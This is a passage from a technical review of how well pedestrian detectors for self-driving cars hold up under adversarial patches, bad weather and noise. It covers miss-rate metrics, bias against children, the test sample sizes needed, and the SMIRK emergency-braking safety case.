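Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, tested adversarial training specifically on people. Printed patches and patterned clothing can hide a person from a detector. To defend against both, the researchers trained Faster R-CNN on images in which about half of the objects carried small misleading patches and the whole picture was also very slightly altered. They trained it on all 80 classes of COCO and then measured how well it detected people in two other collections. One, Inria, consists of real photographs. The other places a computer-generated person in real scenes:

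| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, slight changes only | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inria, clean | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Inria, misleading patch | 37.3% | 56.1% | 77.6% |
| Generated person, clean | 86.4% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Generated person, first clothing pattern | 0.2% | 30.5% | 60.2% |
| Generated person, second clothing pattern | 0.3% | 39.6% | 56.4% |

These perturbations were tailored to the defended detector, and the training did not include clothing patterns. The score on clean photographs fell by less than one percentage point, far less than on VOC. Inria is an easy test, though. By the same measure, the ordinary RetinaNet and FCOS in the study by Lyssenko and colleagues scored only 44% and 48% for pedestrians in nuScenes, so the loss could be much larger in real traffic.

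Stronger perturbations sometimes made training less effective. When Li, Zhu and colleagues doubled the width of the patches used in training, the score fell from 78.3% to 63.4% against misleading patches and from 50.8% to 24.6% against the first clothing pattern. They suspect that the larger patches destroyed too much of the object. The same problem arises when an image is labelled "pedestrian" after noise has erased the person in it.

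The protection also varied between detectors. FCOS scored 55.1% against the first clothing pattern, but the transformer-based DN-DETR scored only 16.8%. All these scores are average precision, so they do not measure how often each detector missed a person at the threshold a car would use.

*AdROD* (2026), a study of detectors for autonomous driving, found that adversarial training gave less protection when the test perturbations differed from those used in training. Of two adversarially trained detectors, the one whose training perturbations differed from the test perturbations in both kind and object class did noticeably worse.

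### Weather, darkness and sensor noise

Cars encounter bad weather more often than misleading shirts, and the evidence on training for it is mixed. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024) reports a clear gain. The researchers made three altered versions of each selected training image, including versions with simulated rain, and had the detector process them together with the original. This gave the best results on rainy images and raised the score on clear ones from 0.245 to 0.263, so here training on perturbed images did not reduce clean accuracy.

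Pedestrians did not benefit in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025). Its authors used an image-editing model to add bad weather to training images. In one set of results, the scores for pedestrians were lower with the edited images in all five conditions:

| Condition | Pedestrians, basic training | Pedestrians, with edited images | Vehicles, basic training | Vehicles, with edited images |
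|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.359 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.576 |
| Fog | 0.277 | 0.236 | 0.515 | 0.558 |
| Night | 0.222 | 0.173 | 0.392 | 0.382 |
| Rain | 0.151 | 0.102 | 0.513 | 0.498 |
| Snow | 0.221 | 0.212 | 0.518 | 0.480 |

Most of these differences are within or close to the stated margins of error, which are between 0.02 and 0.05 for pedestrians. The drop at night is the clearest. In fog, the score for vehicles rose about as much as the score for pedestrians fell. The average over pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights therefore barely changed, from 0.255 without the edited images to 0.256 with them, and doesn't show the loss for pedestrians.

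Infrared cameras can capture people in the dark, but detectors that use their images are also sensitive to perturbations. *WiSE-OD* (2025) found that accuracy dropped sharply as simulated corruptions such as fog, frost and blur became more severe. Noise was especially harmful in a dataset whose images were already low quality. A detector that combined a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning on infrared images was more stable.

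*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that improved both clean accuracy and robustness to noise, blur and worst-case changes. In infrared images, some classes, such as people and cars, usually keep the same order of brightness when the weather changes. During adversarial training, the method adjusts the loss according to whether the detector's predictions fit this order, with more weight on the pairs of classes whose order is most stable. So adversarial training need not reduce clean accuracy if it also supplies reliable information that ordinary training neglects.

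Simulated weather can make a detector look more robust than it is. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people from the air in search and rescue, cites earlier work in which corruptions that followed the scene's geometry exposed failures that flat image filters had not. Simulated fog that doesn't vary with distance is an example of a flat filter.

### An experiment that would combine both

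A literature search found no study that trains a pedestrian detector with both unequal costs and perturbed images and reports misses and false alarms separately. The closest match is class-weighted adversarial training, which Li, Chen and Hu included in their comparison. When searching for harmful changes to an image, it weights each object depending on how common its class is, not how dangerous a miss would be. Averaged over 20 classes, it scored 69.0% on clean images and 32.2% under perturbation with the robust backbone, practically the same as the unweighted version.

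Researchers could fill the gap by training the same detector on nuScenes four times, once for each combination of costs (equal or at a ratio of 10) and images (unaltered or perturbed). The cost ratio should multiply the whole loss on each pedestrian, because changing the focal loss exponent has little effect on the loss for pedestrians the detector is about to miss. The perturbations should include fog, darkness, blur and sensor noise. The lidar recordings in nuScenes supply the distances needed to simulate fog properly.

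The researchers would then vary each detector's threshold and plot the critical pedestrians it misses against its false alarms, using clear drives, simulated bad weather, and real drives at night and in rain. The lidar points inside a false box would give its distance, filling the gap that Lyssenko and colleagues left. Kaul and colleagues' measures, described earlier, could then show how serious each error was. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a dataset that labels how critical it is to perceive each road user, taking their movement into account. This dataset could serve as a second test.

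Each version would need several training runs and far more than 159 critical pedestrians, or a difference of four or five people would again be hard to interpret. Lyssenko and colleagues adapted an already trained detector in only about four passes through the training images, so repeated runs should be feasible.

If the theory in the earlier sections is right, training on perturbed images with equal costs for misses and false alarms will sometimes increase misses, and adding the cost ratio will reverse this. The most informative comparison is between a detector trained with both perturbed images and the cost ratio and an ordinary detector with a lower threshold. Retraining is worthwhile only if the retrained detector misses fewer critical pedestrians in bad weather at the same number of false alarms.

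## Testing whether the classifier errs on the safe side

If a retrained classifier misses fewer pedestrians than the old one, it may be better at telling people from empty road, or it may just predict "pedestrian" more often. Comparing the two classifiers at equal false alarms, as described earlier, can distinguish these explanations, whereas a single accuracy figure cannot.

### Comparing trade-off curves

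In the earlier example with body shape and fine texture, the two rules miss these shares of pedestrians when both raise the same share of false alarms:

| False alarms | Natural rule, clean inputs | Noise-trained rule, clean inputs | Natural rule, noisy inputs | Noise-trained rule, noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003% | 0.75% | 80% | 11% |
| 20% | under 0.001% | 0.06% | 52% | 2.2% |

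The natural rule does better on clean inputs and the noise-trained rule does better on noisy ones, so retraining produced a different classifier. In the bell-curve example, every objective only moved the boundary, so this comparison would show no difference between the objectives.

The thresholds in the table are reset for noisy inputs, but a car can do this only if it recognises that its inputs are noisy. Engineers should therefore also measure misses and false alarms on perturbed images using the threshold set on clean ones. With thresholds that give 5% false alarms on clean inputs, the natural rule misses 29% of pedestrians on noisy inputs and raises false alarms on 41% of clear patches. The noise-trained rule misses 4.4% of pedestrians and raises false alarms on 12.5% of clear patches.

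A detector has no fixed number of empty places to count, so researchers plot its misses against false alarms per image. They usually condense the curve into the log-average miss rate. They read off the miss rate at nine levels of false alarms, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image, and take the geometric mean:

log-average miss rate = exp( ( ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉ ) / 9 )

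Very different detectors can have the same log-average miss rate. Suppose detector A misses 10% of pedestrians at all nine false-alarm levels, while detector B misses 40% at the four strictest levels, 10% at the middle one and 2.5% at the four loosest. Both score 10%, but B misses four times as many pedestrians as A at 0.01 false alarms per image and a quarter as many at one per image. Even 0.01 per image is 360 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second, so a car may need a stricter level than any the score covers.

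The score also depends on which pedestrians are included. Researchers normally compute it on a "reasonable" subset, limited to pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues list ten published detectors tested on CityPersons, a collection of labelled street scenes. The detectors' scores on this subset range from 8.7% to 11.0%, while the published scores for people less than 65% visible range from 32.6% to 53.3%.

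### Misses close to the car

Someone standing right in front of the car can fall outside the reasonable subset, while a small figure on a distant pavement counts in full. Feifel and colleagues therefore sorted errors into eight categories, using labels that assign every pixel to an object:

| Error | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Miss, foreground | Clearly visible person at least 190 pixels tall |
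| Miss, background | Clearly visible but smaller person |
| Miss, hidden by surroundings | Person partly behind a car, sign or plant, or cut off by the edge of the picture |
| Miss, hidden by a crowd | Person partly behind other people |
| Miss, hidden by both | Person partly behind objects and other people |
| False alarm, wrong size | Box centred on a pedestrian but too large or too small |
| False alarm, wrong place | Box that partly overlaps a pedestrian |
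| False alarm, ghost | Box unrelated to any pedestrian |

They consider ghosts, which are detections where no one is present, the most disruptive false alarms, since a badly placed box at least marks a real person. Their safety-focused score is a log-average miss rate that counts only foreground pedestrians and is measured against ghosts per image.

They trained 44 detectors, 11 from each of four designs. The study appeared in November 2025 but carries a 2022 copyright, and its detectors belong to that generation. The averages for each design were:

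| Design | Log-average miss rate, reasonable subset | Log-average miss rate, foreground against ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |

The design that came second on the usual score came last on the safety-focused score. In the foreground, the design ranked last on the usual score did about as well as the overall winner, given the variation between training runs.

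Both columns average over nine thresholds, but a car uses only one. For each detector, the researchers also looked for the highest threshold at which it missed as few foreground pedestrians as possible. At these thresholds, 37 of the 44 detectors found all 348 pedestrians, and the other seven missed one each. All 11 detectors of the MDLA-UP-34 design found everyone, despite the design's poor average. However, the detectors also produced many ghosts at these thresholds, and even the best one produced 0.48 per image. The number of ghosts varied greatly between training runs of the same design, and the log-average miss rate did not predict it.

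The 190-pixel limit corresponds to a person 1.7 m tall at about 22 m, which is the stopping distance the researchers calculated for a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 44 m, where an adult is only about 95 pixels tall and counts as background. A child 1.1 m tall reaches 190 pixels only within about 14 m. A team using these categories should base the limit on distance and the car's speed.

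### Scoring errors by braking and steering

Kaul and colleagues, whose braking formula appeared earlier, also score an error by how hard the car would have to steer to avoid a collision. If the car must move sideways by y in the time T that remains after its reaction time, the sideways acceleration is

a = 2y / T²

A car 1.8 m wide has to move 1.65 m sideways to pass a person 0.5 m wide in the middle of its path with a safety margin of 0.5 m. At 50 km/h, with the person 28 m ahead, this requires a sideways acceleration of 1.1 m/s². If the classifier misses the person for one more second, the required acceleration rises to 6.4 m/s², which exceeds the score's cap of 5 m/s², set to keep the car from rolling over.

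The two scores can differ. In one recording, a detector missed a vehicle ahead for 38 frames. The braking score reached its maximum of 10 m/s², but steering at about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough, provided the next lane was free.

Scores of this kind also change how detectors compare on false alarms. One system tracked 36,239 nonexistent cars and another tracked 40,172, but the first system's false tracks lasted longer. Braking for them would have reduced speed by a total of 60,242 m/s, compared with 39,955 m/s for the other system.

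The weak point is deciding which objects the car could hit. The main test checks only whether a collision is physically possible within five seconds and ignores lanes, so it counted 98% of the missed objects as possible collisions. About 90% of the missed cars with critical braking scores were outside the car's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. A stricter test, which assumes that everyone keeps moving as they are, counted only 2% of the missed objects. That assumption is riskier for pedestrians, who can change direction much faster than the cars and trucks in these experiments.

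### Which pedestrians the classifier misses

A low average miss rate can hide a group that the classifier misses often. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and used the labelled positions of their joints to work out their poses. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% on average. These features raised the miss rate:

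| Feature | Increase in miss rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| A hidden hip, knee or ankle | 21.1 |
| A hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist | 12.2 |
| A hidden eye, ear or nose | 4.7 |
| Legs together instead of apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Arms straight instead of bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side instead of the back | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side instead of the front | 3.0 |

A parked car hides the legs of people stepping out from behind it, and drivers see people crossing the road from the side, so two of these weaknesses affect pedestrians in particular danger. The pose differences remained when the researchers included only people more than 110 pixels tall, which rules out distance as the main cause.

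Lowering the threshold shrinks these gaps in percentage points, but not necessarily in proportion to the overall miss rate. At a threshold of 0.75, the ALFNet detector missed 60.6% of pedestrians, with a gap of 9.2 points between the two leg positions. With no threshold, it missed 7.2%, and the gap was 2.0 points, a larger share of the miss rate. A more cautious classifier can therefore miss fewer people in every group and still miss the same groups disproportionately often.

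More worryingly, Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that the best detectors of the time did clearly worse on children than on adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight newer detectors on 19,524 adults and 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults, and all eight did worse on children. Cascade R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 26.6% of children and 5.1% of adults. At night, the average miss rates rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults, though the figure for children is based on only about 70 of them.

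The detectors' average miss rates for women and men were nearly equal by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. The average difference in miss rate between people with lighter and darker skin was not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children look smaller in the picture. Their comparison of the sizes of the boxes around children, adults and missed pedestrians fits this explanation, but the training images may also contain too few children. Comparing miss rates for children and adults of the same height in pixels would test the explanation more directly. A team can add pictures of children or weight them more heavily if the training images contain too few, but it may need a sharper camera if children are too small to recognise.

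Neither study measured false alarms, so the detectors' overall miss rates cannot be compared at the same false-alarm rate. A team checking its own classifier should compare each group's miss rate before and after retraining, with the false-alarm rate held fixed. Robust training can harm the more varied class, and it may also harm a varied or rare group within that class.

### Perturbations nobody modelled

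Even a test on perturbations kept out of training, as recommended earlier, assumes a particular distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, instead search a whole set of distributions for the one that harms the classifier most:

conservative robustness = lowest value, over all permitted distributions, of the probability that the classifier stays right

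If the set contains every distribution within the limit ε, the most harmful one puts all its probability on the worst change, so the result equals worst-case robustness. With a smaller set, the result lies between worst-case robustness and robustness to any one distribution in the set.

The search leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small second network to generate harmful noise. This network controls a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, draws coarse patterns from it, and enlarges them to image size while keeping every pixel change within the limit. After training, the researchers draw fresh noise for test images and count how often the classifier still classifies them correctly.

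For changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, two networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 gave these results:

| Perturbation | ResNet18 correct | ResNet50 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Learned harmful noise | 76.3% | 86.8% |
| Worst-case search with three steps | 3.1% | 5.8% |

ResNet18 is the more robust network under both standard kinds of noise but the less robust one under the learned noise, so a team that tested only the standard kinds might choose the wrong network. Across 12 networks and three image collections, the conservative figure ranged from 52% to 87%, and the figure for uniform noise from 83% to 97%. As in *PRBench*, these percentages count only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

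The estimate is less conservative than its definition implies, because the search does not reliably find the most harmful distribution. In theory, noise that can adapt to each image does at least as much harm as noise that ignores the image. But in the ResNet18 experiments, accuracy was 84.2% with noise adapted to the image and 73.3% with noise that ignored it. Noise adapted only to the label lowered accuracy to 64.9%, well below the 76.3% in the table. The true minimum could be lower still, so a good result does not guarantee the classifier's worst-case accuracy.

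The method has not been tested on road scenes. A team working on pedestrian detection could run the search only on pedestrian patches and look for noise that makes the classifier miss them. The team would also need a different limit on the noise, since fog and darkness can change pixels by far more than 16 levels, but only in certain patterns.

### How many pedestrians a test needs

Suppose a classifier misses nobody in a test with n pedestrians. If its true miss rate were 0.1%, the probability of this result would be 0.999ⁿ. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, a team needs

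0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 pedestrians

If a detector misses none of n pedestrians, its miss rate is below approximately 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 pedestrians with no misses, 4,700 with one miss, or 6,300 with two. Even a detector that found all 348 foreground pedestrians used by Feifel and colleagues would only be shown to have a miss rate below 0.9%. The actual evidence is weaker because the researchers chose each threshold on the same 348 people. Detecting all 159 critical pedestrians in the nuScenes experiment would have shown a miss rate below 1.9%.

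These numbers apply to each group and condition separately. A team needs about 3,000 test examples of children at night to show a miss rate below 0.1% for them.

The pedestrians must also be independent, and neighbouring video frames, as noted earlier, are not. At 10 frames a second, someone who stays in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames. A standard correction divides the number of frames by

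1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of frames per person and r is the correlation between errors in different frames of the same person. With m = 50 and r = 0.9, the divisor is 45. So 3,000 frames of 60 people are worth about 67 independent pedestrians, and zero misses would show only a rate below 4.5%. Different people filmed on the same drive are not fully independent either, so it is safer to count whole recordings, as Patel and Jung did. For the same reason, teams should keep each recording entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

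### SMIRK, a worked safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Carmakers rarely publish theirs. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides a complete safety case for the pedestrian-recognition part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, on a simple rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

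When the simulated radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then filters out images that look unlike the training data. If the first network detects a pedestrian and the second accepts the image, the car brakes at full power.

The team identified two hazards, which were that the system could miss a pedestrian or brake for nothing. It rated the first as more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian and cannot counteract unnecessary braking. It set the network's confidence threshold at 0.448 to meet the limit on false alarms.

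Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The main requirements and results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
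| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone raised too many false alarms, and the filter fixed this. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system met every requirement. However, their written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of five-image runs, while their results table allows 3%. The result, 2.3%, meets only the 3% limit.

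The filter's results also show why every comparison should include both kinds of error. Within 80 m, the filter removed 307 false alarms but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false alarm avoided. About half of the network's original false alarms were poorly placed boxes around real children, so braking would have been right. The ratio would be very different on a road, where most images contain no pedestrian, because 97% of the images in this test contained one.

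Nearly all the added misses were of one pedestrian, a male construction worker. The test images also showed a businesswoman and a child, and none of the three appeared in training. With the filter, misses of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, or 3.8% of his images, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. The filter apparently treated a man in work clothes as a non-pedestrian. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single such error could prevent the car from braking at all.

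The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all of them, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. In 13 drives towards objects such as cones and cubes, it never braked. It also had no failures when the team repeated the drives with small random changes.

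The drives were scripted combinations, not a random sample of real encounters, so the 25 successful detections don't put a limit on the failure rate in real traffic. Even with a random sample, they would show only that the rate is below about 11%, by the arithmetic above. The 208,884 images are also weaker evidence than they seem because they come from 1,848 scripted scenes with the three pedestrians and 40 with simple shapes.

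Borg and colleagues argue that their evidence is sufficient for the narrow conditions they defined, and claim little beyond them. They state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They did not consider deliberate attacks, and they acknowledge that the simulator had hardly any variety in non-pedestrian objects. They also gave every simple shape the same basic radar signature, and warn that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.
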